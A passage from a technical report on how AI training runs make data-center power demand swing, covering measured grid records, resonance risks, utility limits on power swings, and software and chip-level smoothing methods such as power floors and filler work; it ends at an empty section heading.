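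That is not its only frequency. A smooth wave has just one, but this pattern stays flat for 20 seconds, drops suddenly and jumps back. Reproducing those sharp edges takes a sum of smooth waves at whole multiples of the basic frequency, called harmonics: 0.045 Hz, 0.091 Hz, 0.136 Hz and so on. If the drop has depth *A* and power is low for a fraction *d* of the cycle, the wave at the *n*th multiple has an amplitude of

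$$a_n = \frac{2A}{n\pi}\,\left|\sin(n\pi d)\right|$$

Here *d* is 2/22. The fifth wave, at 0.227 Hz, still has 70 percent of the amplitude of the first. About a third of the variance in power lies above 0.2 Hz, even though the pattern repeats less than three times a minute. A site with long steps can therefore still produce power swings at the faster frequencies.

Shorter steps raise every frequency in the series. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* considers steps of 1 to 10 seconds, which have fundamental frequencies of 0.1 to 1 Hz. Power can also fluctuate faster within each step. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) describes fluctuations of 5 to 30 Hz during the high-power phase.

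### The published production trace

Choukse and colleagues published power readings from a large production job on racks of H100 servers. Power jumps between high and low levels, with its spectral energy concentrated between 0.2 and 3 Hz. These frequencies correspond to cycles of a third of a second to five seconds, though longer cycles can also contribute to this range through their harmonics.

Chaudhary and colleagues digitized the published curve and found that 70 percent of its variance lay between 0.1 and 5 Hz, including 30 percent between 0.2 and 1 Hz. The variance was therefore concentrated in the wider band, but not especially tightly. In six traces from single servers, less than 4 percent of the variance lay between 0.2 and 1 Hz. Those servers exchanged data only internally, over much faster links, so tests on one server are a poor guide to the frequencies of power swings in a large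 run.

The curve covers only 152 seconds and shows relative power, not megawatts. That is long enough for about seven 22-second cycles but too short to show how often checkpoints recur. The curve supports conclusions about the frequency of power swings, but not about how much a whole site's demand changes.

### A year of measurements from the grid side

Records from Dominion Energy, a utility in Virginia, cover a much longer period. In July 2025, after a transmission line went out of service, its operators saw power on another line swing by 10 to 15 MW and suspected that the grid had become unstable. Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues traced the swings to a data center rated at 100 MW (*Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior*, 2026). Its demand had been cycling the same way before the outage, but the swings became conspicuous only when the outage redirected the flow onto one line.

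The team then examined about a year of data, starting when the site first drew power:

| Basic frequency | Length of one cycle | When it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 Hz | 1.4 s | mid-June to early September 2024, then never again |
| 0.2 Hz | 5 s | the most common pattern over the year |
| 0.4 Hz | 2.5 s | nearly a year after the site first drew power |

Each pattern lasted at least several days. In *When AI Data Center Dynamics Shift*, Mishra, Delaree and colleagues (2026) study what appears to be the same site and identify it as an AI training load. They attribute such changes to developers altering the schedule, how they split the model or other training settings. In three hours of July data, they also found five bursts of faster activity between 1 and 7 Hz on top of the slow cycle.

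All three basic frequencies fall within the range that Choukse and colleagues reported, confirming it with a different kind of measurement. But the swings were much smaller than the 49 MW calculated above for a full-site run. The run may have used only part of the site, or the dips may have been shallower. Dominion could see the site's demand but not the jobs causing it. If the site was running near its 100 MW rating and its accelerators made up the same share of demand as in the example, a full pause would have caused a drop four to six times as large as the swings Dominion recorded.

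### What softens the swings inside a site

Accelerators in one run do not all change their power draw at the same instant. Ardestani and colleagues found timing differences of milliseconds between accelerators and between racks at Meta's site, even during synchronized pretraining. These differences lower the sharpest peaks in total power, which helps Meta fit more equipment under each power limit, but they barely affect a dip that lasts half a second.

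Power supplies slow the swings a little more. Power on the chip can jump in less than a millisecond, as *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* notes, but the supply stores some energy and adjusts its input more slowly. In a test in *AI Load Dynamics* (2025), a 1-kilowatt supply fed a single graphics card, and when the card's demand jumped by about 180 W, the current from the wall followed tens of milliseconds later. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) cites an industry report that supplies hold their input current steady for one to two cycles of the grid's alternating current. As a result, a whole facility needs roughly 50 milliseconds to move from one power level to another.

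The effect of such a delay depends on the frequency of the swing. If the supply spreads each change evenly over a time *w*, it multiplies a swing of frequency *f* by

$$\frac{\sin(\pi f w)}{\pi f w}$$

When *w* is 0.05 seconds, a power supply passes 99.6 percent of a 1 Hz swing, 96 percent of a 3 Hz swing, 64 percent of a 10 Hz swing, and none of a 20 Hz swing. Power supplies therefore filter out much of the fast fluctuation in the chips' power draw but pass nearly all of the swings in the range where Choukse and colleagues found most of the energy.

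Shedding 60 MW in 50 milliseconds is a ramp of 1,200 MW per second, which is still extremely fast for the grid. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) gives a lower range, tens to hundreds of megawatts per second, for job starts, checkpoints, recoveries and exchanges. The two figures can both be right if real transitions usually take longer than the power supplies require. Chaudhary and colleagues assume half a second in their model, which would make the 60 MW drop a ramp of 120 MW per second.

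### Overlapping communication with computation

Developers can shorten the dips by letting accelerators compute while they communicate. The backward pass starts at the model's last layer and works toward the first, so the gradients for the last layers are ready early. The software can send those while the accelerators compute the rest. Power stays high during this part of the exchange because the matrix units are still busy.

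Power dips only during the exposed part of the exchange, when the accelerators have nothing left to compute. The exposed time is the total exchange time minus the part that software overlaps with computing. In a step with 2.44 seconds of computing and 0.56 seconds of exposed communication, overlapping another 0.28 seconds would halve the dip's length. It would also shorten the step by 9 percent and reduce the amplitude of the power swing at its fundamental frequency by 43 percent.

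The dip would be nearly as deep, though, because accelerators that wait for 0.28 seconds fall to almost the same power level as those that wait for 0.56 seconds. Overlap makes dips shallower at the grid connection only when the gap becomes shorter than the power supplies' response time. By the calculation above, a 20-millisecond gap would cause a dip there of 40 percent of the full depth.

Overlapping communication with computation usually leaves some communication exposed. The backward pass computes the first layers' gradients last, so no backward computation remains to overlap with their communication, and the next step cannot begin without the updated parameters. Choukse and colleagues say that most data-parallel training still has a significant wait at the end of each step. Meta planned its cluster around software that overlaps the two well, yet Ardestani and colleagues report large swings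 when a single pretraining job occupies most of the accelerators. Because overlap also speeds up training, developers of large runs have probably already made the easiest improvements.

### How little site-level data is public

Most studies of how these swings affect the grid don't use measured power data. Cheerla and Yogarathnam reviewed 160 documents on data centers' electrical behavior and found that almost all the simulations of oscillations used power profiles that were synthetic or derived from computer activity logs. Of the 19 published field observations they cataloged, most concern data centers or cryptocurrency mines that reduced their load after a grid fault. Only one, the Dominion record, shows power rising and falling with a workload's own cycle.

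The studies also build on one another. In *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), Ko and Zhu represent training as alternating high and low phases whose lengths vary randomly around a fixed average. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) uses the same equations and adds a slow drift, because one slow component can lengthen every step for a long time. Dominion's records give some support for the drift, since the site's frequencies shifted continuously in December 2024. Chaudhary and colleagues base the timing in their model on the 152-second trace from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA.

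Because there are so few measurements, sources disagree about even basic features of the power cycle. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) describes the exchange of gradients as a brief spike in power. In the load model from the same university, the exchange is the deepest dip in the cycle, and the server measurements also point to a dip.

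The largest gap in the public data is the size of the swings. According to the load model paper, no public source measures the amplitude at a whole facility or the share of accelerators whose power rises and falls together. Dominion's figure of 10 to 15 MW is an exception for amplitude, but nobody can calculate how closely the accelerators were synchronized without knowing how many were training. Google reports swings of tens of megawatts but doesn't give the size of the cluster.

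Operators may not be able to answer the question from their routine records either. The power supplies in Meta's racks average their readings over one second, and the monitoring system stores a value only every few seconds. A 0.56-second dip appears at little more than half its true depth in a one-second average, and a reading taken between two dips misses both.

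## What fast power swings do to the grid and the limits operators set

Power swings can harm the grid in three ways. Demand can change faster than power stations can follow, voltage near the site can flicker, and a modest swing repeated at the wrong frequency can build into a large oscillation, sometimes hundreds of miles away. Training is especially likely to cause such oscillations because a run repeats the same swing for weeks.

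### Demand that outruns power stations

A grid stores very little energy, so generation has to match demand from second to second. When demand drops suddenly, generators speed up and the grid's frequency rises above its normal 60 Hz (50 Hz in Europe). Operators pay some power stations and batteries to correct small mismatches continuously, a service called regulation. *Large Load Performance Requirements* (2026), a survey of grid rules by the Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG), reports that in August 2024, demand from large loads in Texas, mostly cryptocurrency mines, sometimes changed by more than the regulation that the grid operator, ERCOT, had bought.

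A single 100 MW site hardly affects the frequency of a large grid. In July 2026, data centers in Virginia shed about 3,800 MW after a line fault, and the frequency reached only 60.092 Hz, according to Cheerla and Yogarathnam. At the same ratio, pausing the 100 MW run in the example, which sheds 60 MW, would raise the frequency by less than 0.002 Hz. Fast ramps matter more on small grids and where many sites change demand together. The New York State Reliability Council's *Reliability Risks Summary* (2026) warns that fast ramps may exceed what existing power stations can follow.

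### Flicker near the site

When a site draws more power, the voltage at its connection falls slightly, and neighbors on the same lines may see their lights dim. The size of the drop depends on the strength of the local grid, which engineers measure by short-circuit capacity, the power that would flow into a short circuit at the connection.

In the example's high estimate, the 100 MW site's demand dips by 49 MW at the end of each step. This would change the voltage by about 1.4 percent at a weak connection with a short-circuit capacity of 1,000 megavolt-amperes (MVA), and by 0.1 percent at a strong one with 10,000 MVA. Both figures assume a typical line and no equipment to correct the voltage. People begin to notice flicker when changes of roughly 1 percent recur every second or two, so the dips might draw complaints at the weak connection but would not at the strong one.

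### How a small push builds a large oscillation

Generators on a grid behave somewhat like weights joined by springs. When disturbed, they swing against one another at certain natural frequencies, called modes, until friction-like effects damp the motion. A load whose power draw rises and falls at a mode's frequency adds energy in every cycle. Engineers call the resulting motion a forced oscillation, and they call its buildup near a natural frequency resonance.

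For a simple mode with natural frequency *f*<sub>0</sub>, a push repeated at frequency *f* produces a larger response than a steady push of the same strength, by a factor of

$$A = \frac{1}{\sqrt{(1-r^2)^2 + (2\zeta r)^2}}, \qquad r = \frac{f}{f_0}$$

where ζ is the damping ratio, which is zero for a mode that would swing forever. At resonance, *r* is 1 and the factor is 1/(2ζ). One of the test grids in *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads*, a simulation study led by ETH Zurich, has a mode at 0.624 Hz with a damping ratio of 4.2 percent. By this formula, a push at exactly that frequency is amplified 12 times, and the oscillation reaches 95 percent of its full size in about 18 seconds. A push 10 percent slower is amplified only about five times.

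Different parts of the power system respond to different frequencies:

| What oscillates | Frequency |
|---|---|
| Regions of the eastern US and Canadian grid against one another | 0.16–0.32 Hz |
| Regions of the western grid | 0.20–0.90 Hz |
| Regions of the Texas grid | 0.62–0.73 Hz |
| A power station against its neighbors | roughly 1–2.5 Hz |
| Control systems of solar plants, wind farms and similar equipment | 5–35 Hz, mostly below 15 |
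| Shafts of turbines and generators | 5–35 Hz, mostly below 20 |

ESIG takes the regional figures from a 2021 NERC document, and they can change as power stations open and close. The 0.2 Hz pattern, the most common in Dominion's records, falls within the range of a north-south mode of the eastern grid, but the 0.4 Hz pattern matches none of that grid's modes.

A turbine's long steel shaft can twist back and forth, and repeated twisting can crack it. ESIG gives a simulated example of a 900 MVA generator whose shaft has a natural frequency of 14 Hz. A nearby data center's demand oscillates by about 200 MW at 1 Hz and 50 MW at 14 Hz, and the shaft's torque grows to four times its rated value. A shaft can survive any number of cycles below a certain torque, but its life is limited above that. Engineers read that life from a fatigue curve, which typically levels off near 10 million cycles. At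 14 Hz, a training run would reach that number in just over eight days.

But 50 MW at 14 Hz is a severe assumption. If a 1 Hz pattern had dips proportioned like those in the 100 MW example, its harmonics would supply at most 26 MW at 14 Hz, and the site's power supplies would reduce that to about 10 MW. The rest of the 50 MW would have to come from fast fluctuations within each step.

### Oscillations observed on real grids

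In the clearest example of resonance across a large grid, a power station caused power to oscillate at 0.25 Hz across the whole eastern grid for about 18 minutes on January 11, 2019. In *EI Oscillation Event*, Fritch (2019) reported swings of 200 MW around Florida and 50 MW around New England.

NERC's *January 11, 2019 Eastern Interconnection Forced Oscillation Event* traces the event to a steam turbine at a gas-fired plant in Florida, though it is sometimes blamed on a load. The turbine's control system received a faulty input. Bielak (2021), in *Interconnection Oscillation Disturbances*, adds that a voltage-measuring transformer had failed. According to a presentation by Zhu (2022) of EPRI, the controls then closed and opened the turbine's valves about every four seconds, which happened to match the period of one of the grid's natural oscillations. The oscillation ended when the plant's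 operator took the unit out of service.

The 2019 event shows that one source can drive swings across half a continent, though it is not evidence about data centers. A training run with four-second steps would cause power swings at the same frequency. If its power draw dipped by 49 percent, a site drawing about 400 MW could produce swings of 200 MW before any amplification.

Three oscillations recorded at data centers had different causes. The training job itself caused the first, the 0.40 Hz cycling at Dominion's training site, and there is no published evidence that the grid amplified it.

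The second oscillation, also on Dominion's network, had a frequency of 14.7 to 14.8 Hz and lasted about two hours. Cheerla and Yogarathnam report that the site's owner traced it to the uninterruptible power supplies (UPS), the battery units that keep servers running when grid power fails. Their input circuits, which convert the grid's alternating current, interacted with the network. A natural oscillation at 10 to 11 Hz gradually lost its damping, then sustained itself at the higher frequency. An outside disturbance, a small voltage sag once a second, exposed the problem. The oscillation did not require training to produce power swings at 14.7 Hz, so smoothing the training load in software alone might not have prevented it. It still matters for turbines, because its frequency is close to that of the shaft in ESIG's example.

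The third occurred inside a Meta facility in 2017, where engineers measured components of 49 and 71 Hz at a switchboard and a server rack. Cheerla and Yogarathnam attribute these to interactions between the servers' power supplies and the building's wiring. The two frequencies lie 11 Hz below and above the grid's 60 Hz, which is the pattern a 60 Hz current produces when its strength rises and falls 11 times a second. The measurements came from inside the building, so they don't show how much of the oscillation reached the grid.

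NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) reports "significant oscillations that occur in seconds," which leave operators little or no time to respond. The update does not identify the sites or give the size of the oscillations.

### Sudden losses that begin with a grid fault

The best-known data-center disturbance, which was unrelated to training cycles, began on July 10, 2024, when a fault struck a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia. Automatic equipment repeatedly tried to restore the line, causing six voltage dips in about 82 seconds. Data centers responded by moving about 1,500 MW of demand to backup power, where it stayed for hours.

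Many UPS systems count voltage dips and disconnect from the grid after a set number, often three, regardless of what the servers are running. The July 2026 loss of 3,800 MW also began with a line fault, although equipment cleared that one correctly. The first sites to disconnect raised the network voltage, which caused more sites to disconnect.

These events and power swings need different remedies. Operators are writing "ride-through" rules that specify which voltage dips a site must tolerate and how quickly its demand must return afterward. A site could meet those rules while its demand still swings by tens of megawatts in every training step.

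### What the simulations show

Few cases have been observed, so most evidence about larger sites comes from simulations. The ETH Zurich team tested how large a swing a grid can withstand. In its first test, a data center averaging 150 MW made up a tenth of the demand at one point on a small grid. The team switched the data center's demand between a high and a low level at the grid's natural frequency, and increased the gap between the two levels in steps.

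With a connection of 2,000 or 3,000 MVA to the wider grid, the oscillations stayed bounded. With 1,000 MVA, voltage collapsed when the swing between high and low power reached 160 MW. Standard stability checks, which consider small disturbances, would not have revealed this danger, because the oscillation mode had a very high damping ratio of 24.5 percent and the same grid would have recovered easily from a single small disturbance.

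The conditions were extreme, though. The connection's short-circuit capacity was lower than the 1,500 MW of demand it helped supply, and the site's demand had to swing between 70 and 230 MW, or by 70 percent of its peak, to cause collapse. With the local generator's damping cut to a tenth, a swing of about 83 MW was enough, which is 43 percent of the site's peak and less than the example's 49 percent. The tolerable swing rose to 149 MW when the frequency of the swings was 10 percent lower, and to 273 MW when it was 10 percent higher.

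The same study found that the harmonics of a power swing can cause resonance. Swings at 0.2 Hz and 0.12 Hz excited a mode near 0.6 Hz through their third and fifth harmonics, respectively, but less strongly than swings at 0.6 Hz did.

The combined effect of several sites depends on their locations and the timing of their power swings. In simulations, two data centers in the same region swinging in sync caused roughly twice the voltage oscillation of a single site. When one started half a cycle later, the oscillation fell to about 3 percent of the single-site level. But two unrelated training runs are unlikely to stay exactly half a cycle apart for long, so operators can't count on this cancellation without coordinating the runs. For sites in different regions, the swings partly canceled at one pair of locations and reinforced each other at another.

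*Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* tests less regular swings on models of the western and northeastern US grids. Oscillations became stronger when the sites' frequencies were closer together or single sites were larger. Spreading sites across the grid could also worsen the oscillations, because the sites then excited several modes. But the study assumes training cycles of 0.5 to 1.5 Hz, which are faster than the 0.2 and 0.4 Hz patterns in Dominion's records.

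These results show that resonance from training is physically possible and identify the conditions that make it worse, but they are poor evidence of how likely it is. Cheerla and Yogarathnam found that none of the data-center models of forced oscillations they reviewed had been tested against a measured oscillation. No published case seems to show a training run damaging a generator or driving a wide-area oscillation. But the swings that Dominion measured were only 10 to 15 MW, so the lack of damage there is weak evidence of what would happen at sites of 500 MW or more.

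### Three kinds of limit

A technical limit on power swings can take three forms. A ramp limit caps how fast demand may rise or fall, usually in megawatts per minute. A short-term range limits how far demand may move within a few seconds. A frequency limit caps the size of oscillations at each frequency, so it can be stricter near the frequencies at which the grid naturally oscillates.

Most of the values below come from ESIG's survey. Those for Southern Company, a utility group in the southeastern United States, come from Cheerla and Yogarathnam.

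| Operator | Ramp limit | Limit on short-term swings or oscillations |
|---|---|---|
| ERCOT, Texas | none specified | – |
| Alberta Electric System Operator | 10 MW per minute | 0.016 MW per tenth of a second, 0.16 MW in total |
| American Transmission Company, US Midwest | 0.5 MW per second for changes above 50 MW | less than 25 MW within 5 seconds |
| Energinet, Denmark | 60 MW per minute | – |
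| Fingrid, Finland | adjustable, at most 50 MW per minute | no cyclic fluctuation; no size given |
| Southern Company | – | 10 MW at 0.1–5 Hz, 2.5 MW at 5–55 Hz |

The Alberta figures are from an August 2025 draft, and the final rules of June 2026 may differ. The draft's oscillation limit allows almost the same rate of change as its ramp limit of 10 MW per minute, which equals 0.017 MW per tenth of a second. The draft therefore requires nearly flat demand at every timescale. Southern Company's limit applies separately to each 0.1 Hz slice of the frequency range. *Emerging Performance Requirements from a Utility Perspective* (Fuller, 2026) explains that the division at 5 Hz separates oscillations between regions and between power stations from higher-frequency oscillations in turbine shafts.

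NERC has not set a numerical limit on power swings. In May 2026 it issued a Level 3 alert, its highest level, titled *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). The alert lists seven actions for grid companies, such as installing fast recorders at data centers and studying which areas are vulnerable to instability. Companies had to report their progress by August 3, but NERC cannot penalize them for not taking the actions.

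One action is to collect each site's expected maximum ramp rate in megawatts per minute. That unit works better for planned curtailments than for the power swings within a training step, because a site whose demand dips by 49 MW and recovers within a second may show almost no change from one minute to the next. In October, NERC's board adopted its first reliability standards for large computing loads, but they still need approval from the federal energy regulator and are not yet enforceable.

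Engineers disagree about whether every site should face the same limit. ESIG's *Large Loads Requirement Philosophy* (2025) explains that a uniform limit needs no study and stays valid when the grid changes, but may impose needless costs on sites that pose little risk. A limit based on a study can fit the location, but the turbine shaft data such studies need is "very hard or impossible to get."

The ETH Zurich results support taking location into account when setting limits. At three points on one simulated grid, the largest tolerable swing ranged from 124 to 434 MW, so a single limit in megawatts would have been too strict at some points or too loose at others. At each point, the largest tolerable swing was a little under two-thirds of the demand there.

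Frequency limits are also hard to apply to training because a developer who changes a run's settings can change the frequencies of its power swings, as apparently happened at Dominion's site. If a study finds a shaft frequency of 14 Hz, ESIG suggests prohibiting swings from 12 to 16 Hz to allow for errors. A run that met this limit could later break it, so the operator would have to check again after each change. ESIG prefers a simpler rule, that large loads should not introduce forced oscillations at all, with frequency-specific limits only for those the site cannot remove.

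### The 100 MW run under these limits

A planned curtailment can meet every ramp limit in the table. Spread over its 15 minutes' notice, the example's 25 MW cut needs a sixth of the ramp rate that Alberta's draft allows. A sudden pause would break all the limits. Shedding the full 60 MW within them would take at least six minutes in Alberta, two minutes under the American Transmission Company's rule, 72 seconds in Finland and one minute in Denmark. The operator could lower power caps in stages before stopping the run, as long as the final drop was small enough.

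The swings within each step are harder to bring within the limits:

| Rule | Swing in the example | Permitted | Reduction needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Transmission Company | 49 MW | 25 MW | about half |
| Southern Company, below 5 Hz | 17 MW at 0.33 Hz | 10 MW | 42% |
| Alberta's draft | 49 MW | 0.16 MW | 99.7% |

The Southern Company row uses the amplitude of the largest single frequency component in the repeating pattern. The next component, at 0.67 Hz, also exceeds the limit. Above 5 Hz, the harmonics of the 3-second step are at most about 2 MW each, so the run would meet the 2.5 MW limit there unless faster fluctuations within the step added to them.

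Dominion's measured swings of 10 to 15 MW would meet the first two rules without smoothing, but they are at least 60 times the limit in Alberta's draft.

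## Smoothing demand with extra computation and chip power controls

The most direct way to steady a site's power demand is to make the accelerators draw extra power during dips, either by running unneeded arithmetic on their matrix units or by burning power in some other way. Both methods reduce the swings but use more energy.

The price depends on how deep and how long the dips are. Suppose the accelerators draw *P*<sub>work</sub> while computing and *P*<sub>dip</sub> while waiting, and spend a share *d* of the time waiting. A power floor *P*<sub>floor</sub>, a minimum draw that they keep up even without useful work, leaves a swing of *P*<sub>work</sub> − *P*<sub>floor</sub> and raises average power by

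$$\Delta P = d\,(P_{\text{floor}} - P_{\text{dip}})$$

In the 100 MW example, the accelerators draw 70 MW while computing and 21 MW during the dips, which take up 0.56 of every 3 seconds. The site averages 91 MW.

| Floor, share of rated power | Swing left | Extra average power | Extra site energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 49 MW | – | – |
| 60% | 28 MW | 3.9 MW | 4.3% |
| 65% | 24.5 MW | 4.6 MW | 5.0% |
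| 90% | 7 MW | 7.8 MW | 8.6% |
| 100% | none | 9.1 MW | 10.1% |

A 60 percent floor would meet Southern Company's limit below 5 Hz, and a 65 percent floor would just meet the American Transmission Company's limit. Alberta's draft would require a floor of 99.8 percent. These figures hold only if the floor responds instantly and the chips never exceed their rated power.

A power floor increases energy use more for runs that spend more time communicating. According to *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters*, dense models spend well over half of each step computing, but some mixture-of-experts runs spend more than half communicating. If the example's accelerators waited half the time, a 90 percent floor would raise the site's energy use by 28 percent.

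SemiAnalysis' *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt Scale* estimates that dummy work costs a gigawatt site tens of millions of dollars a year. The example gives a similar figure when scaled up tenfold. Dummy work to maintain the 90 percent floor would draw 78 MW, which costs about $34 million a year at an assumed $50 per megawatt-hour.

### Software that fills the dips

Firefly, the software that Choukse and colleagues built, runs a second program beside the training program on every accelerator. When activity counters on the chip fall below a preset level, the second program starts a series of matrix multiplications, scaled to the shortfall. Firefly can hold an accelerator at up to 100 percent of its rated power. A useful low-priority job could fill the dips instead, but the software would have to save and restore that job's state around each one, which would delay the smoothing and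 slow the main run.

The hard part is timing the filler work, because NVIDIA's reliable counters update every 100 milliseconds, while a 20 Hz swing would require the software to intervene every 50 milliseconds. In the example, if filler work started 100 milliseconds late, the full dip would reach the grid, because the site's power supplies respond within about 50 milliseconds. If it stopped 100 milliseconds late, it could lengthen each training step by up to 3 percent.

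Firefly therefore reads faster counters about once a millisecond, which ties up many CPU cores. The counters also cannot distinguish training from filler work, so the filler program has to back off periodically to check whether training has resumed. NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service, which lets two programs share an accelerator, helped bring the slowdown below 5 percent.

When the smoothing program shares an accelerator with the training job, a fault in one can crash the other. A crash could then end the smoothing just as the run's power falls furthest. Cloud customers usually control the accelerators directly, so a provider can't install the smoothing software without the customer's help. The software may also need retuning whenever the training job changes.

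Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes a way to detect that training has resumed without backing off. A small program repeatedly sends the accelerator a nearly empty task and times how long it takes to finish. On an idle chip the task returns quickly, and on a busy one it waits in a queue. The controller compares the average time with two thresholds:

- below the lower one, it starts filler work;
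- between the two, it changes nothing;
- above the upper one, it stops filler work at once, because training and filler work are competing.

Each measurement might average 100 of these tasks, each limited to 25 microseconds, so it takes at most 2.5 milliseconds. Two measurements are enough to detect a change, so the reaction time is about 5 milliseconds. A gap that short would reach the grid at about a tenth of its full depth, or 5 MW in the example. But the thresholds differ between machines, and each accelerator needs its own high-priority CPU thread. Oracle demonstrates the method on a synthetic workload and calls the slowdown negligible without giving a figure.

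Ardestani and colleagues at Meta ran filler work continuously, so they did not have to decide when to start it. They had considered triggering it from events in the training software, but this would have required substantial changes to PyTorch. Triggers based on power readings failed because Meta's monitoring was too slow to start or stop the work in time.

Their smoother sends a continuous stream of instructions to the matrix units and uses only data already in the chip's registers, so it takes no space in the accelerator's memory or shared cache. By itself it draws nearly 800 W per GB200. It also times its own instructions. When they take longer than a calibrated threshold, training must be using the same part of the chip, and the smoother gives up that part. Engineers turn the whole system on with a single setting. (SemiAnalysis gives the name of one such switch as "pytorch_no_powerplant_blowup".)

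The smoother slowed training by less than 3 percent, and the training-related pulses disappeared entirely on a region-scale cluster. This result is better than expected from the 800 W figure, since Meta's accelerators may draw up to 1,020 W. The power used by communication, which continues during the dips, may explain the difference.

Google can do what Meta found too intrusive because it designs both its accelerators (TPUs) and the compiler that prepares programs for them. Gan and Ranganathan modified the compiler to look for signs of a coming power change, such as the markers where chips synchronize, and to balance the activity of the chip's main computing blocks around them. In their test, power swings shrank by nearly 50 percent and the chip's temperature swings fell from about 20°C to 10°C. Training slowed by less than 1 percent, and average power rose slightly. In the example, a cut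 of that size would meet Southern Company's limit and be borderline for the American Transmission Company's.

Even small slowdowns matter because smoothing runs all year. At a 3 percent slowdown, a run loses 263 hours of training a year. With fifty curtailments of three hours each, it would lose 150 hours if the operator paused it each time, or about 43 hours if the operator used power caps. The published slowdown figures are upper bounds, so the real loss may be smaller, but a developer could easily lose more training to smoothing than to occasional curtailment.

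### Ramp rates, power floors and stop delays

NVIDIA's GB200 can smooth power demand itself. Microsoft says in *Power stabilization for AI training datacenters* (2025), a blog post about the paper by Choukse and colleagues, that it developed this feature jointly with NVIDIA. The developer can program it from within the machine, or the cloud provider can program it from outside without the customer's cooperation.

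| Setting | What it does | Possible value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp-up rate | limits how fast power rises when work begins | 7 W per second, or 0.5 MW per second for the site |
| Power floor | sets a minimum draw while a job is running | 90%, or 900 W |
| Stop delay | keeps the chip at the floor for a time after work stops | a few seconds to a few minutes |
| Ramp-down rate | limits how fast power falls after the delay | 7 W per second |

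When work starts, the chip lifts a temporary power cap in stages, so the first steps run slowly. When work stops, it burns power to stay at the floor. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* explains the process on the GB300, the GB200's successor. Driver software detects a drop in the running average of power and switches on a hardware burner. If training resumes, the burner stops instantly. Otherwise, it lowers its draw at the programmed rate and then switches off.

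The stop delay is difficult to choose because a checkpoint that blocks training can idle the accelerators for three minutes. If the delay is shorter than the stall, power starts to ramp down, and training resumes under a cap that rises only gradually. If the delay covers the whole stall, a 90 percent floor uses up to 2.7 MWh each time. With a save every 20 minutes, that averages 8 MW, about as much as filling all the dips between steps. Shortening checkpoint stalls also reduces the energy a power floor uses.

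Choukse and colleagues tested the feature on a GB200 with an artificial workload that switched between high and low power, using a floor of 65 percent. To estimate the effect on real training, they simulated a 90 percent floor on the power trace from their production job, which raised total energy use by 10.5 percent. This figure is plausible, since the formula above gives 8.6 percent for the whole example site and 12.9 percent for its accelerators alone. However, the trace comes from H100 servers, which lack the feature.

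The feature's circuitry also wears out, at a rate that depends on how often it works and how much extra energy it burns. NVIDIA's management software reports the percentage of life remaining. Choukse and colleagues consider the expected life reasonable compared with the typical five-year life of an accelerator, but say that only real use will confirm this. Oracle estimates one to two years, depending on use, and concludes that the feature is impractical in the long term. Neither published any wear data, but both could be right, since a run with 3-second steps would trigger the floor more than 10 million times a year, far more often than at a site that used the feature only when jobs start and stop.

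### Why a 100 MW job exceeds a 10 MW band

Choukse and colleagues call a utility's limit on short-term swings the dynamic power range. The GB200 allows a floor of at most 90 percent of rated power. At the other end, the chip may exceed its rated power for about 50 milliseconds, as long as it keeps to that rating over a full second. The lowest ceiling an operator can set for these brief peaks is 110 percent. If accelerators with a combined rating of *P* can move between a floor φ and a ceiling *c*, the range is

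$$R = P\,(c - \varphi) = P\,(1.1 - 0.9) = 0.2\,P$$

The power draw of a 100 MW job can therefore change by 20 MW. If the utility allows a change of only 10 MW, the chip's controls cannot keep that job within the limit, and the largest job that could comply is 50 MW.

The calculation counts the whole 100 MW as accelerator power and assumes that the peaks reach the grid. Relaxing either assumption changes the result:

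| Accelerators' share of the 100 MW | Range if peaks reach the grid | Range if they do not |
|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 20 MW | 10 MW |
| 70 MW, as in the example | 14 MW | 7 MW |
| 50 MW, closer to published breakdowns | 10 MW | 5 MW |

Choukse and colleagues say that designers usually intend the rack's power supplies to hide these peaks, but that this depends on the system. At a real site, the chip's controls alone would therefore have difficulty keeping demand within the 10 MW band, but they could sometimes do it. Peaks that reach the grid also make looser limits harder to meet. With them, the example needs a floor of about 75 percent instead of 65 to satisfy the American Transmission Company.

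Choukse and colleagues suggest adding software like Firefly to narrow the power range further where the 90 percent floor is too low. Firefly can fill dips to 100 percent, leaving only the peaks above that level, which would amount to 10 MW if accelerators drew all of the job's power. The site would then use extra energy, and the software would slow the job.

### What newer chips have changed

NVIDIA does not seem to have published a higher maximum floor for the GB300 or later chips. NVIDIA's *Power Smoothing Information*, which covers the GB200's generation and newer ones, describes the floor setting as a percentage from 0 to 100. But each device reports its own highest permitted value, so that range doesn't show what any particular chip allows.

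More importantly, newer racks include energy storage. The GB300's power shelves have capacitors that cover brief dips, so the chip's power cap and burner are needed mainly at the start and end of a job. Vera Rubin, NVIDIA's next generation, also combines power smoothing with storage, according to Jon Peddie Research's *Rubin makes inference a rack problem*.

NVIDIA's newer controls suit this division of labor. They allow two power floors, a secondary floor that applies while the accelerator is working and a primary floor that takes over when a moving average of power falls close to the secondary floor. An operator could set the secondary floor low and average power over several steps. A half-second dip would then barely lower the average, so the chip would burn little or no extra power and the capacitors could fill the dip. If the run stopped, the average would keep falling and the primary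 floor would engage. The controller can also base the primary floor on recent average power instead of a fixed percentage, so a lightly loaded chip need not burn extra power to reach 90 percent.

With enough storage, a site could therefore stay within a 10 MW band without a higher floor. The 90 percent limit still matters on GB200 racks with the older power supplies, and on newer ones when a dip outlasts the capacitors.

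### Staggered starts and offset timing

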